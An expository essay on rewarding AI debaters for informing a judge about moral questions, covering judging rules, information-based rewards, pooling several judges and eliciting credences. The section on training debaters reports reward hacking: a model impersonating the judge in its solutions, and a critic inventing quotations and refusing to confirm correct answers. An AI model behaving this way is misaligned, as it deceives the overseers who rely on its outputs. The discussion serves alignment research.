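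Kovařík and Carey derive a warning sign that doesn't require an answer key, which makes it useful for moral questions. The test is to repeat the same debate with the speaking order reversed. If the judge ends at 0.3 in one order and 0.8 in the other, any answer between them is an equally good choice for the debaters, and at least one of those answers must be 0.25 or more from the truth. Agreement between the two orders doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, though, as in the farm example, where the judge ends at 0.5 either way.

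Contests work better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. The order then makes no difference, and each debater should use its strongest arguments. For example, a judge starts at even odds that boiling lobsters is wrong. One argument for this view multiplies the odds by 8 and another multiplies them by 2, while two arguments against it each divide the odds by 4. After one turn each, the judge's odds are 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. After two turns each, the judge's credence is 0.5, which is the credence that all the evidence supports.

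Moral arguments are probably not often independent. Evidence that lobsters feel pain affects the verdict only if their pain matters morally, so the strength of one argument depends on whether the judge accepts another. The judge in the model also has an accurate prior, and Kovařík and Carey suggest that the bad cases might become normal if the judge is biased.

### When an honest verdict teaches nothing

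Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in a 2020 forum post, "How should AI debate be judged?". He argues that having the judge favour the side that seems more likely to be right, or report an honest probability, is a poor way to train debaters, both early and late in training.

In the earlier example of a long sum, debaters can settle the answer by repeatedly splitting the list, even if the judge can add only two numbers at a time. But early in training neither debater is reliable, so the judge has no reason to believe a claim about half the list or an objection to it, and a debater who tries splitting the list gains nothing. Even exposing a lie may earn no reward, because showing that an argument for 92 is bad doesn't show that the sum is 91.

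Late in training, the judge may have learned that the debater who answers first is usually right. The judge then believes that debater and dismisses the other's objections, so the first debater has no incentive to be honest.

Demski considers two other rules. The first, often used in school debating, treats unanswered points as established, but this rewards whoever speaks last. Under the second, whoever states a falsehood first loses, but then the safest strategy is to assert an answer and refuse to support it.

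The early problem affects every reward based on the judge's credence in the main question. If an argument leaves this credence at 0.6, the divergence, the absolute shift and the realised entropy reduction are all zero. Expected information gain avoids part of the problem, because it rewards a good question even if the answer changes nothing. But if no possible answer would move the judge by itself, the expected gain is also zero. In the odd-or-even example, if the judge thought each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first nine revelations would earn no reward and the tenth would earn one bit. An ethical argument with many steps could have the same problem.

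A contest can avoid this problem because its judge can follow rules about how to argue instead of simply reporting a belief. In the comments, Paul Christiano describes one such rule. When the debaters disagree about a claim made in support of an answer, the rest of the debate is about that claim, and the judge decides the winner on it alone. If nobody challenges a claim, the judge assumes that the debater could have defended it in the time remaining. A debater who gives a false sum for half the list then risks losing, because the opponent can keep narrowing the dispute to two numbers that the judge can add.

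Demski worries that a dishonest debater might refuse to break its argument down, or might spread a circular argument over too many steps for the debate to expose the circularity. Christiano replies that a judge who can't verify the last step should stay uncertain about everything that depends on it. He doesn't think the problem has been a major obstacle in practice, because debaters who offer arguments simple enough to settle in the time available usually win. But he calls it an open question how much a judge can infer from knowing that a claim would survive a debate of a given length.

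Another commenter would keep the honest judge and provide the missing early guidance by first training the debaters on human debates. The commenter also suggests assigning one debater to argue "yes" and the other "no", so that the judge can't guess who is right from who answered first. Demski accepts that this greatly reduces the problem, but mentions the objection that the best answer to a yes-or-no question is often "it depends" or that both sides are wrong. This is probably true of many moral questions.

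### Training debaters to win

The best evidence for the contest comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind experiment with competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model that doesn't learn during training judges whether Alice's answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, while Bob's is the remainder. One model learns both roles. In the debate runs, the researchers used the answer key only to measure progress. In separate runs for comparison, they trained Alice either without Bob or directly on the answer key.

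Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| How Alice was trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
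| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and Bob | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The two-point improvement is modest and comes from only three runs without Bob and four with him. The more important result is that accuracy didn't collapse, because without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. In early runs without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers had to limit him to 50–150 words. He still complained about trivial ambiguities, and by the end of training he rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when his instructions told him to. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy nearly to the level she had reached with the stronger judge.

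In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They don't mind if Bob lies, because after training they keep only Alice's first answer. That makes sense for training a model to answer well, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to think through a moral question by listening to the debate, since half of what they hear may be unreliable.

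The paper also warns that value judgments may behave differently from mathematics. A judge model can check a calculation, but without an objective truth to check against, it may have much more trouble telling sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible or flattering.

A critic's usefulness also depends on how the judge treats it. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge label answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, compared with letting the model that wrote the answer defend it unopposed. They didn't train any debaters. They measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. The critic improved it by 14.0 points for one pair of Qwen models and for a Gemini pair, and by 15.7 for a Claude Opus pair, mostly because the judges endorsed fewer wrong answers or, in the Opus case, rejected fewer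 right ones. For the other two pairs, the changes were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting correct answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, add mathematics problems and report that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

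It isn't clear that the critic has to be trying to win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions to please the judge lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. But selecting the most damaging critiques had no clear effect on accuracy. The main results cover only 28 problems, and this kind of selection is much weaker than training. Google DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that the critic does need to be trying to win, since a critic that didn't learn along with Alice was no better than having no critic. Allowing draws gave no improvement either.

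### Training models to inform

In another experiment in the Google DeepMind paper, the researchers stopped training Alice and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for labelling her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant supporting Alice when she was right and refuting her when she was wrong, he improved only slowly. He could evidently recognise correct solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too stubborn, but they didn't investigate further. A reward for reducing the judge's uncertainty would also depend on how the judge responds to arguments, so debaters might learn slowly from it too.

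Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained debaters on a different reward based on beliefs. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover earns more by exposing claims on which the estimator's probability is wrong. This is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error in a claim that is too hard to refute. Guan and Hou used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no sustained improvement in either role. The estimator often gave probabilities near 0.5, and the prover's smaller claims sometimes had little to do with the original one. These models are very small, so the result is weak evidence about what more capable debaters could learn.

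Rewards for gaining information have worked better in other tasks. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions, with a bonus for each question that raised the model's own probability of the secret word. Its 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for a standard method without the bonus. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) rewarded questions about a secret number mainly by the fraction of remaining candidates they eliminated, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve the game about as often as leading models. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) combines the immediate gain from a question with an estimate of its later benefits, which might help with arguments that become useful only several steps later. These results suggest that debaters could learn faster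 from rewards for individual contributions than from a reward for the final verdict alone. But the Twenty Questions method requires knowing the right answer in advance, while *ECHO* relies on truthful replies and an exact calculation of what the player should believe, and nobody in either game gains by misleading the player. The Twenty Questions bonus also rewards increases in probability without penalising decreases. In the lobster debate, even if the trainer knew that boiling was wrong, this bonus would be 0.848 bits every time the judge's credence went from 0.5 back up to 0.9, so the debaters could keep collecting it by repeating the same reversal.

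## Which of the judge's beliefs should be measured

The trainer has to choose a target question before calculating the reward, because a judge can be uncertain about several things at once. Someone judging a debate about boiling lobsters alive may be unsure whether it is wrong, whether lobsters feel pain, and which moral theory is correct. An argument can resolve one of these doubts without affecting the others. In Twenty Questions, the choice is obvious because the player wants to know only the secret word.

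### Verdict, theory, crux or action

Suppose a judge is evenly split between utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and that given either theory, the judge's credence that boiling lobsters alive is wrong would be 0.9. A utilitarian would object that lobsters probably suffer, while Kant thought that cruelty to animals makes people callous towards each other. But the judge's credence that white lies are wrong would be 0.1 given utilitarianism and 0.9 given Kantian ethics. The table shows the expected information gain, in bits, from finding out each answer.

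| What the judge finds out | Measured on the theory | On boiling lobsters | On white lies | Average of the two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which theory is correct | 1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| Whether boiling lobsters is wrong | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.234 |
| Whether white lies are wrong | 0.531 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

Learning which theory is correct reduces the judge's uncertainty about the theories by one bit. It doesn't reduce uncertainty about the lobster verdict, because the judge's probability for that verdict would stay at 0.9 whichever theory was correct. Learning the verdict reduces uncertainty about the verdict by 0.469 bits, but it tells the judge nothing about which theory is correct, because the verdict was equally likely under both.

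One reason to measure the judge's beliefs about the theory is that a correct theory would help with many verdicts. But the entropy of those beliefs depends on how finely the trainer divides the theories. If the trainer splits utilitarianism into four equally likely versions, the judge's uncertainty doubles from 1 bit to 2. A debate about which version is best could then earn a reward even if all four give the same verdict about lobsters.

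Machine learning has a similar problem when a program has to choose which examples people should label for it. The standard method picks the examples that should reveal most about the model's parameters (its internal settings). *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this fails. A model has to make predictions for points between 0 and 1, but the method collects data further and further from that range. The information gained about the parameters grows without limit, while the information gained about the predictions shrinks to zero. In the paper's experiments, the standard method also became less accurate when it had more examples to choose from, because it found more obscure ones. A debater rewarded for reducing uncertainty about the judge's whole moral outlook might likewise spend the debate on infinite populations.

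Bickford Smith and colleagues instead measure the expected gain on a prediction about a case drawn at random from those that matter. A trainer could do the same by listing some moral cases and averaging the expected gain over them, as in the last column of the table. This rewards general moral insight only when it bears on the listed cases. The drawback is that the judge has to give a credence for every case and the trainer has to choose the cases.

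A crux is easier to check, because somebody can often find out the answer. But measuring the reward on the crux rewards debaters for reducing uncertainty about the crux, when the goal is to reduce uncertainty about the main question. Learning whether shrimp feel pain removes one bit of the earlier judge's uncertainty about pain, but only 0.296 bits of uncertainty about whether eating shrimp is wrong.

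There is also no fixed list of cruxes. When Reber and colleagues compared forecasts of basketball games, two forecasts of a game yielded about four distinct cruxes and nine yielded 28, with no sign of levelling off. They note that forecasts can disagree about a crux and still reach the same conclusion. Two people might make the same bet on oil, one because she expects demand to keep growing and the other because he expects supply to shrink faster than demand. Settling their disagreement might not change either bet. Small differences in wording can also change a crux's answer. Dai and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar cruxes that both specified a number, such as a threshold. The numbers differed in 84% of the pairs, and in 24% one crux came out "yes" and the other "no". It therefore seems better to reward a crux for what it should reveal about the verdict.

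The target could also be the judge's belief about which action is best. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021) selects data by how much they reveal about which decision is optimal, partly to avoid learning about options that are very unlikely to be the best. In a debate, "best" has to mean best given all the relevant facts, because the judge already knows which option looks best now. This target still doesn't account for how much the choice matters. For example, a cook may have no idea which of two almost equally humane ways of killing a lobster is better. The cook then has a full bit of uncertainty, even though the choice hardly matters.

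For most moral debates, the verdict is probably the best default, because the judge was asked about it and measuring it doesn't require a list of theories or a scale of stakes. An average over several verdicts is better if the trainer wants arguments that generalise.

### Several judges

A trainer who doesn't want to rely on one person's moral outlook needs several judges and a way to combine their credences. Suppose one judge starts at 0.1 and another at 0.9, and a debate brings both to 0.5. Each is less certain than before, but they no longer disagree. The table compares this debate with two others in which both judges start undecided, one that divides them and one that persuades them both. All rewards are in bits.

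| What the trainer rewards | 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in each judge's entropy | −0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Fall in disagreement | 0.531 | −0.531 | 0 |
| Fall in the entropy of the average credence | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Average divergence | 0.737 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Each number in the third row is the sum of the two above it. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives the general rule. If $\bar p$ is the average of $n$ judges' credences $p_i$, then

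$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D(p_i \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The last term is the disagreement. It is 0.531 bits when the judges are at 0.1 and 0.9, and zero when they agree.

Rewarding the average fall in entropy encourages debaters to polarise a panel, since two judges who become confident in opposite answers count as much as two who become confident in the same one. Rewarding only the fall in disagreement gives the debater 0.531 bits whether it brings the judges together at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, so it has no incentive to move them towards any particular probability.

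Moving both judges to 0.5 can still be an improvement. If there is a right answer, the judges' squared errors start at 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41, whichever answer is right. At 0.5, each judge's squared error is 0.25. Krüger proves that the judges' average error exceeds the error of their average credence by exactly their disagreement, which here is 0.16, measured in squared error. The judges' average error therefore falls by 0.16, although their average credence is no better than before.

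Expected gains raise another difficulty, because judges who disagree about the verdict also disagree about what the evidence will show. For example, the earlier study of injured lobsters is much more likely to show signs of pain if boiling is wrong. The judge at 0.9 thinks the study will probably show signs of pain, and the judge at 0.1 thinks it probably won't. Each expects their entropy to fall by 0.211 bits. But whatever the study shows, one judge's entropy will fall by 0.374 bits and the other's will rise by 0.531, an average rise of 0.079 bits.

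The reward for this study also depends on how the trainer pools the judges' credences. If the study finds signs of pain, one judge's credence rises from 0.9 to 0.988 and the other's rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Method of pooling | Pooled credence before | Pooled credence after | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: average the credences | 0.5 | 0.744 | 0.179 bits |
| Geometric: multiply the odds and take the square root | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.531 bits |
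| Multiplicative: multiply the odds | 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.905 bits |

A single judge who started at 0.5 and saw this study would move to 0.9. Geometric pooling gives the same answer, linear pooling gives the study too little weight, and multiplicative pooling counts it twice because both judges saw it. This fits *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), which concludes that linear pooling has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one, and that the choice between the other two depends on whether people share their information. Judges who hear the same debate share most of their information, which favours geometric pooling. The drawback of geometric pooling is that a judge who is completely certain can override all the others, because the pooled credence is then also 0 or 1.

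If the panel is supposed to represent the public, procedural fairness may be enough to justify using an average, which gives every judge an equal say and is easy to understand. The book *Opinion Pooling* assesses pooling methods by the purpose they serve, and includes methods that don't reduce the panel to one number. A trainer could keep the panel's whole range, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reward the debaters for narrowing it, but this would also reward agreement on a false answer.

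### A steady 0.5 and a shaky 0.5

Two judges can both have credence 0.5 and differ in how easily they would change their minds. One may have studied the ethics of white lies for years and found the considerations evenly balanced, while the other has never thought about it. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman, 2003) discusses Michael Smith's distinction between *certitude* (how confident someone is in a moral judgement), *robustness* (how well that confidence survives new information) and *importance* (how much the person thinks is at stake). Entropy measures only certitude, so it is one bit for both judges.

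A formula that Bickford Smith and colleagues discuss for machine-learning models can distinguish the two cases. It takes the judge's current entropy and subtracts the average entropy the judge would have after learning which theory is correct. The judge split between utilitarianism and Kantian ethics is at 0.5 on white lies but would move to 0.1 or 0.9, so the result is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The result is zero for a judge who would stay at 0.5 under either theory. This is the same calculation as for disagreement on a panel, with theories in place of judges.

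The result is also the expected information gain from settling the theory, so the proposed reward already takes some account of how unstable the judge's credence is. The reward is large when the answer to a question could shift that credence a lot, and zero when it couldn't shift it at all. A debater can also be rewarded for making the credence more stable without changing it. Suppose a judge has credence 0.25 in a theory on which white lies are wrong with probability 0.9, 0.25 in a theory on which the probability is 0.1, and 0.5 in a theory on which it is 0.5. A debater proposes a way to find out which theory is correct, and it turns out to be the third. The judge's credence that white lies are wrong stays at 0.5, so the realised entropy reduction and the divergence are both zero. The debater still receives the expected gain of 0.266 bits.

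Rewarding stability itself would be risky, because a judge who refuses to listen is as stable as one who has heard everything. Robustness also depends on the kind of information the judge receives. For example, a judge's credence might barely change after many studies of lobster nerves but fall sharply after the first good philosophical objection.

### Arguments without new evidence

Bayes' rule describes how someone should learn from evidence, but many moral arguments don't contain any. Suppose a judge has credence 0.9 that hurting crabs for a trivial pleasure is wrong, 0.9 that there is no morally relevant difference between hurting crabs and eating farmed shrimp, and 0.6 that eating farmed shrimp is wrong. The first two claims imply the third, and the probability that both are true is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the judge's credence in the third should also be at least 0.8. A debater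 can point this out without giving the judge any new information about crabs or shrimp.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that an ideal Bayesian, whose probabilities respect the laws of logic, can't be uncertain about logical facts. Such a reasoner would know that 8,051 isn't prime without having to find its factors, 83 and 97. It could still treat a debater's choice to make an argument as evidence, but it would learn nothing from the argument's logic. So if the trainer models the judge as an ideal Bayesian, pure arguments earn no reward for their content.

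Real judges do learn from them, but the laws of probability don't determine how a judge should respond. The judge could raise the credence about shrimp to 0.8, which would reduce uncertainty about that verdict by 0.249 bits. The judge could also lower the credence that there is no relevant difference from 0.9 to 0.7, which would leave the uncertainty about shrimp unchanged. Or the judge could become less sure about crabs.

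One proposal for learning that doesn't fit Bayes' rule is to adopt the credences that satisfy the new constraint and are closest to the old ones, as measured by a divergence. Assaad and colleagues mention work by Hartmann and colleagues that takes this approach. Suppose a judge has credence 0.9 that hurting crabs is wrong and 0.6 that eating shrimp is wrong, has always treated these questions as unrelated, and now accepts that if the first is true, so is the second. The closest credences that satisfy this are 0.84 for crabs and 0.94 for shrimp. But these numbers depend on the assumption that the judge saw no connection before, and few people could say precisely how connected they thought the two questions were.

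The statistician I. J. Good responded more generally by letting probabilities change through thought alone, and he called these *dynamic* probabilities. A chess player's probability that a sacrifice will win can rise as she analyses the position, even though the position and the rules already determine the answer. Dynamic probabilities are a good description of a judge following an argument, but they don't specify how far the judge's credence should move. They also lack the guarantees that made expected information gain attractive. The judge's credences after thinking need not average out to the credence before, so a debater might be able to push them in a predictable direction.

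*Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaces those guarantees with a weaker one. Its algorithm gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Very roughly, the guarantee is that no trader can make unlimited profits while using only a moderate amount of computation and risking only a limited amount of money. The algorithm often learns to predict which statements are true long before it has the resources to check them.

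For example, if shares were priced at the credences of the judge in the shrimp debate, a trader could buy "eating shrimp is wrong" for 60 cents, "hurting crabs isn't wrong" for 10 cents and "there is a relevant difference" for 10 cents. At least one of these statements must be true, so the trader would pay 80 cents for shares worth at least $1. Capable traders would correct these prices, much as a debater would point out the inconsistency to the judge.

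This correction doesn't require anyone to prove that eating shrimp is wrong. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the framework can assign probabilities to statements that nobody can ever prove or disprove, because it values a trader's shares by considering every way the statements could be true or false without contradiction. That makes it promising for ethics, but it can only expose conflicts between beliefs, so a judge with consistent but terrible moral views would pass the test. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, whereas a debate might last ten turns.

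*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead measures information relative to what an observer can compute. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods available to the observer, and let $L_0$ be the lowest average logarithmic loss that any of them achieves when predicting $Y$ without seeing $X$. If seeing $X$ lowers this to $L_X$, the usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is $L_0 - L_X$. This is Shannon's measure if the observer has unlimited computing power, but otherwise computation can create usable information. For example, an intercepted message in code may be useless until someone decrypts it, although the decrypted version contains nothing that wasn't in the original. Debaters do something similar when they work out the consequences of what the judge already believes, so usable information is probably the best account of what a good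 argument contributes.

Its weakness for moral debates is that the losses depend on the true values of $Y$. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring what it was shown. A reward based on this version could penalise a misleading argument, but only if the trainer knew the right answer. On a moral question, the trainer could define $Y$ as the judge's own opinion after long reflection, which is close to what the model $M$ predicts in Hubinger's market making.

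Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further by separating the patterns that a limited observer can learn from the noise it can't predict. They call the amount of learnable structure *epiplexity* and estimate it from how a neural network's errors fall during training. One of their motivating examples is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. Since the rules are short and AlphaZero saw no human games, the standard theories imply that it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues also show that what a limited observer learns can depend on the order of the data. In a debate, the total reward might therefore depend on whether the judge hears an explanation before or after the argument that relies on it, which it wouldn't for an ideal Bayesian judge. But epiplexity doesn't depend on any particular task, so using it as a reward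 would bring back the problem of obscure but informative material unless it were also tied to a target question.

### What moral uncertainty is about

All these calculations treat "boiling lobsters alive is wrong" as a claim that is either true or false. If there are moral facts, reducing uncertainty about them makes sense in the same way as reducing uncertainty about lobsters' nerves. *Non-cognitivists* think moral judgements mainly express attitudes such as disapproval. If they are right, it is less clear what a judge could be uncertain about.

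Lenman suggests that someone who wonders whether an action is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of himself, perhaps one who is better informed and cleverer, would disapprove of it. On this view, moral uncertainty is about an ordinary factual question: what a certain person would think in certain circumstances. A judge can therefore have credences about it, and an argument can give him information about it by showing him what a cleverer version of himself would notice.

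MacAskill and colleagues object that this leaves out the most fundamental moral doubts, since a judge could know exactly what the improved version would say and still wonder whether it was right. A trainer might accept that limitation because the judge's considered opinion may be the best available target. A more practical problem is that each judge has a different improved self. A judge with a credence of 0.1 and another with 0.9 may both be well informed about their own improved selves. Averaging their credences would then make as little sense as averaging one person's probability of liking olives with another's.

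*Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* (Ridge, 2003) also responds to Smith. In a later account that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, Ridge makes moral certainty depend partly on how strongly a person wants to do what an ideal adviser would approve of, relative to the person's other desires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that falling in love, or wanting ice cream more than usual, would then make people less certain of their moral views. Under this account, a debater could earn a reward by weakening an unrelated desire, such as the judge's desire for ice cream. If the absolute strength of the desire mattered instead, depression would wipe out moral certainty. Desires also have no natural maximum, so it's hard to convert their strength into the number between 0 and 1 that the entropy formula requires.

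*Attitudinal Ambivalence* suggests that moral doubt consists of conflicting attitudes and calls for a different response than uncertain belief does. Someone might feel strongly that a lobster's pain matters and also that a family's traditional meal does. More information could resolve the conflict, for example by showing that the lobster feels no pain. But the person might know everything relevant and still be torn, because both considerations matter. A debater could then make this person sure of one side by weakening a reasonable attitude, which would reduce the measured entropy without improving anything.

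Moral uncertainty could also come from vague concepts. A judge may know exactly what happens to the lobster and still be unsure whether it counts as cruel, just as someone can know a man's exact height and be unsure whether he is tall. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. If they are right, the judge's uncertainty is real, but the debaters can't reduce it. If there is no sharp boundary, the debaters have nothing to discover. They could still propose a more precise definition of cruelty, which might be useful, but the trainer shouldn't reward it as if it were a discovery, because even a bad definition could remove all the uncertainty by making every case clear.

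Finally, being unsure what is right might be like being undecided about what to do. Allan Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* treats moral judgements as similar to plans, and a person who hasn't settled on a plan may not be missing any information. Tossing a coin would end the indecision as well as any other way of deciding, and it would remove a full bit of entropy from a judge at 0.5. On this view, it makes sense to reward debaters for telling the judge facts that bear on the choice, such as whether lobsters feel pain, but not for getting the judge to choose.

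## How a human judge's beliefs can be elicited

Whichever question the trainer chooses, they have to infer the judge's credences from what the judge says or does. Economists call this *elicitation*, and any error in it becomes an error in the debaters' reward.

### Asking, betting and choosing

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a probability. This takes a few seconds and works for any question, but the judge loses nothing by answering carelessly. People also tend to round. If a judge rounds to the nearest 10%, an argument that moves their belief from 56% to 64% earns no reward, because they report 60% both times, while one that moves it from 64% to 66% appears to have moved it by 10 percentage points.

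Betting gives a judge a reason to be careful, because a careless bet can lose money. A judge who will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a claim is true probably has a credence of about 0.6 in that claim, although a judge who dislikes risk might pay less than their credence implies.

The trainer can use repeated choices to measure the judge's credence without the judge's attitude to risk distorting the result. In each choice, the judge picks either $8 if the claim is true or a lottery ticket for $8. The ticket's chance of winning is 10% in the first choice, 20% in the second, and so on. If the judge switches to the lottery between 60% and 70%, the judge's credence lies in that range. Both options offer the same prize, so a judge who dislikes risk has no reason to switch early. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two versions of this method, one in which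 people declare their switching point and one in which the lottery's chance rises until they stop it. The method is slow because it takes about seven choices to find a credence to within a percentage point, and the trainer needs a new credence after every contribution.

Bets on moral claims can't be settled, because nobody can establish that boiling lobsters alive is wrong. The trainer could instead try to infer credences from moral behaviour. Suppose a diner would give up a shrimp dish worth up to 12 units of enjoyment to avoid doing something that, if wrong, would count as a loss of 20 units. The diner's credence that eating shrimp is wrong must then be 12/20 = 0.6. But if the diner would count it as a loss of 40 units, the same behaviour implies a credence of 0.3. The trainer can infer only the product of the credence and the stakes from the diner's choices, so a debater who exaggerated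 the stakes would seem to have changed the credence.

Calculating expected information gain also requires asking the judge questions of the form "what would you believe if?", like those that McCaslin and colleagues put to forecasters. People's answers may be inconsistent. The earlier judge's credences about shrimp (0.6 that eating them is wrong, 0.5 that they feel pain, and 0.9 that eating them is wrong if they do) imply a credence of 0.3 that eating them is wrong if they don't feel pain. If the trainer asks for this fourth credence and the judge says 0.5, at least one of the four answers has to change to make them consistent, and the reward depends on which.

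| Answer that changes | From | To | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating shrimp is wrong, if they don't feel pain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.296 bits |
| Eating shrimp is wrong | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.147 bits |
| Shrimp feel pain | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.104 bits |
| Eating shrimp is wrong, if they feel pain | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.030 bits |

The highest reward is about ten times the lowest, so the trainer should show the judge the conflict and ask for a correction before calculating anything.

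One advantage of conditional questions in ethics is that the trainer can check the judge's answers without knowing which moral views are correct. If biologists later establish that shrimp feel pain, the trainer can tell the judge and see whether the judge's credence in the moral claim rises to 0.9 as predicted. Paying judges for accurate predictions would be a mistake, though, because they could earn the payment by reporting the credence they had predicted, whatever they now believed.

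### Paying for honest answers

A *proper scoring rule* pays for probability reports in such a way that stating one's true credence has the highest expected payment. The logarithmic payment described earlier is one such rule. If the judge's true credence is $p$ and the report is $q$, the expected score is

$$p\log_2 q + (1-p)\log_2(1-q).$$

Under a base-2 logarithmic scoring rule, a judge with a credence of 0.8 expects a score of −0.722 from reporting 0.8, −0.759 from reporting 0.7 and −0.924 from reporting 0.95. Misreporting lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the judge's credence from the report, which is zero only when the two are equal.

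The rule can't determine a payment until the right answer is known. It could work for the crux about whether shrimp feel pain, but not for the question of whether eating them is wrong. Letting a panel of philosophers supply the answer wouldn't solve this, because the judge would then earn the most by reporting the probability that the panel will call eating shrimp wrong. A judge who was sure the panel was mistaken would expect to earn less by saying so.

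Even when the answer is known, people may not respond to the payment as the theory predicts. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) tested the binarized scoring rule, which economists had come to consider the best available. The rule pays people with a chance of winning a fixed prize, $8 in this study, so their attitudes to risk shouldn't affect what they report. Someone who reports probability $q$ for an event wins with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't. The options for someone whose true credence is 0.8 include the following.

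| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honest reporting gives the best expected result, but a small lie lowers it by only one percentage point. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 also looks attractive to someone who doesn't weight the two columns by their probabilities, because it loses 5 points in one and gains 15 in the other.

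Danz and colleagues told 299 students the chance of selecting a red urn rather than a blue one, and the students only had to repeat this number. All the students learned that honest reports would maximise their chance of winning, but different groups received different details about the payment.

| What the students saw | False reports | When the true chance was 50% | When it was anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
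| The chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No details | 20.6% | 17.9% | 22.5% |

In the group with full information, 85% of students misreported at least once in ten rounds, and their false reports tended to be too close to 50%. One student explained that staying at 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning the money. A fifth group started without details of the payment but saw their chance of winning after each round. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two, which strongly suggests that the information about the payment caused the errors.

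Errors of this kind would distort a debater's reward. An argument that moves a judge from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces entropy by 0.278 bits. If the judge reports 0.7 instead, the measured reduction is only 0.119 bits, so the debater loses more than half the reward.

The problem extends beyond one scoring rule. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under another common method. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz et al., 2022) reports that when people simply choose among the payments on offer, most don't choose the one that is theoretically best for them. A review by Danz and colleagues, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

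The practical lesson is to tell judges that honesty pays best and give the details of the payment only to those who ask. In the group without details, one student in 60 asked. About four in five reports in this group were correct, which suggests that people don't need to understand a payment to be honest. This is mildly encouraging for moral questions, but the students only had to repeat a number, which is much easier than working out how confident one is that boiling lobsters is wrong.

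### Paying judges by comparing their answers

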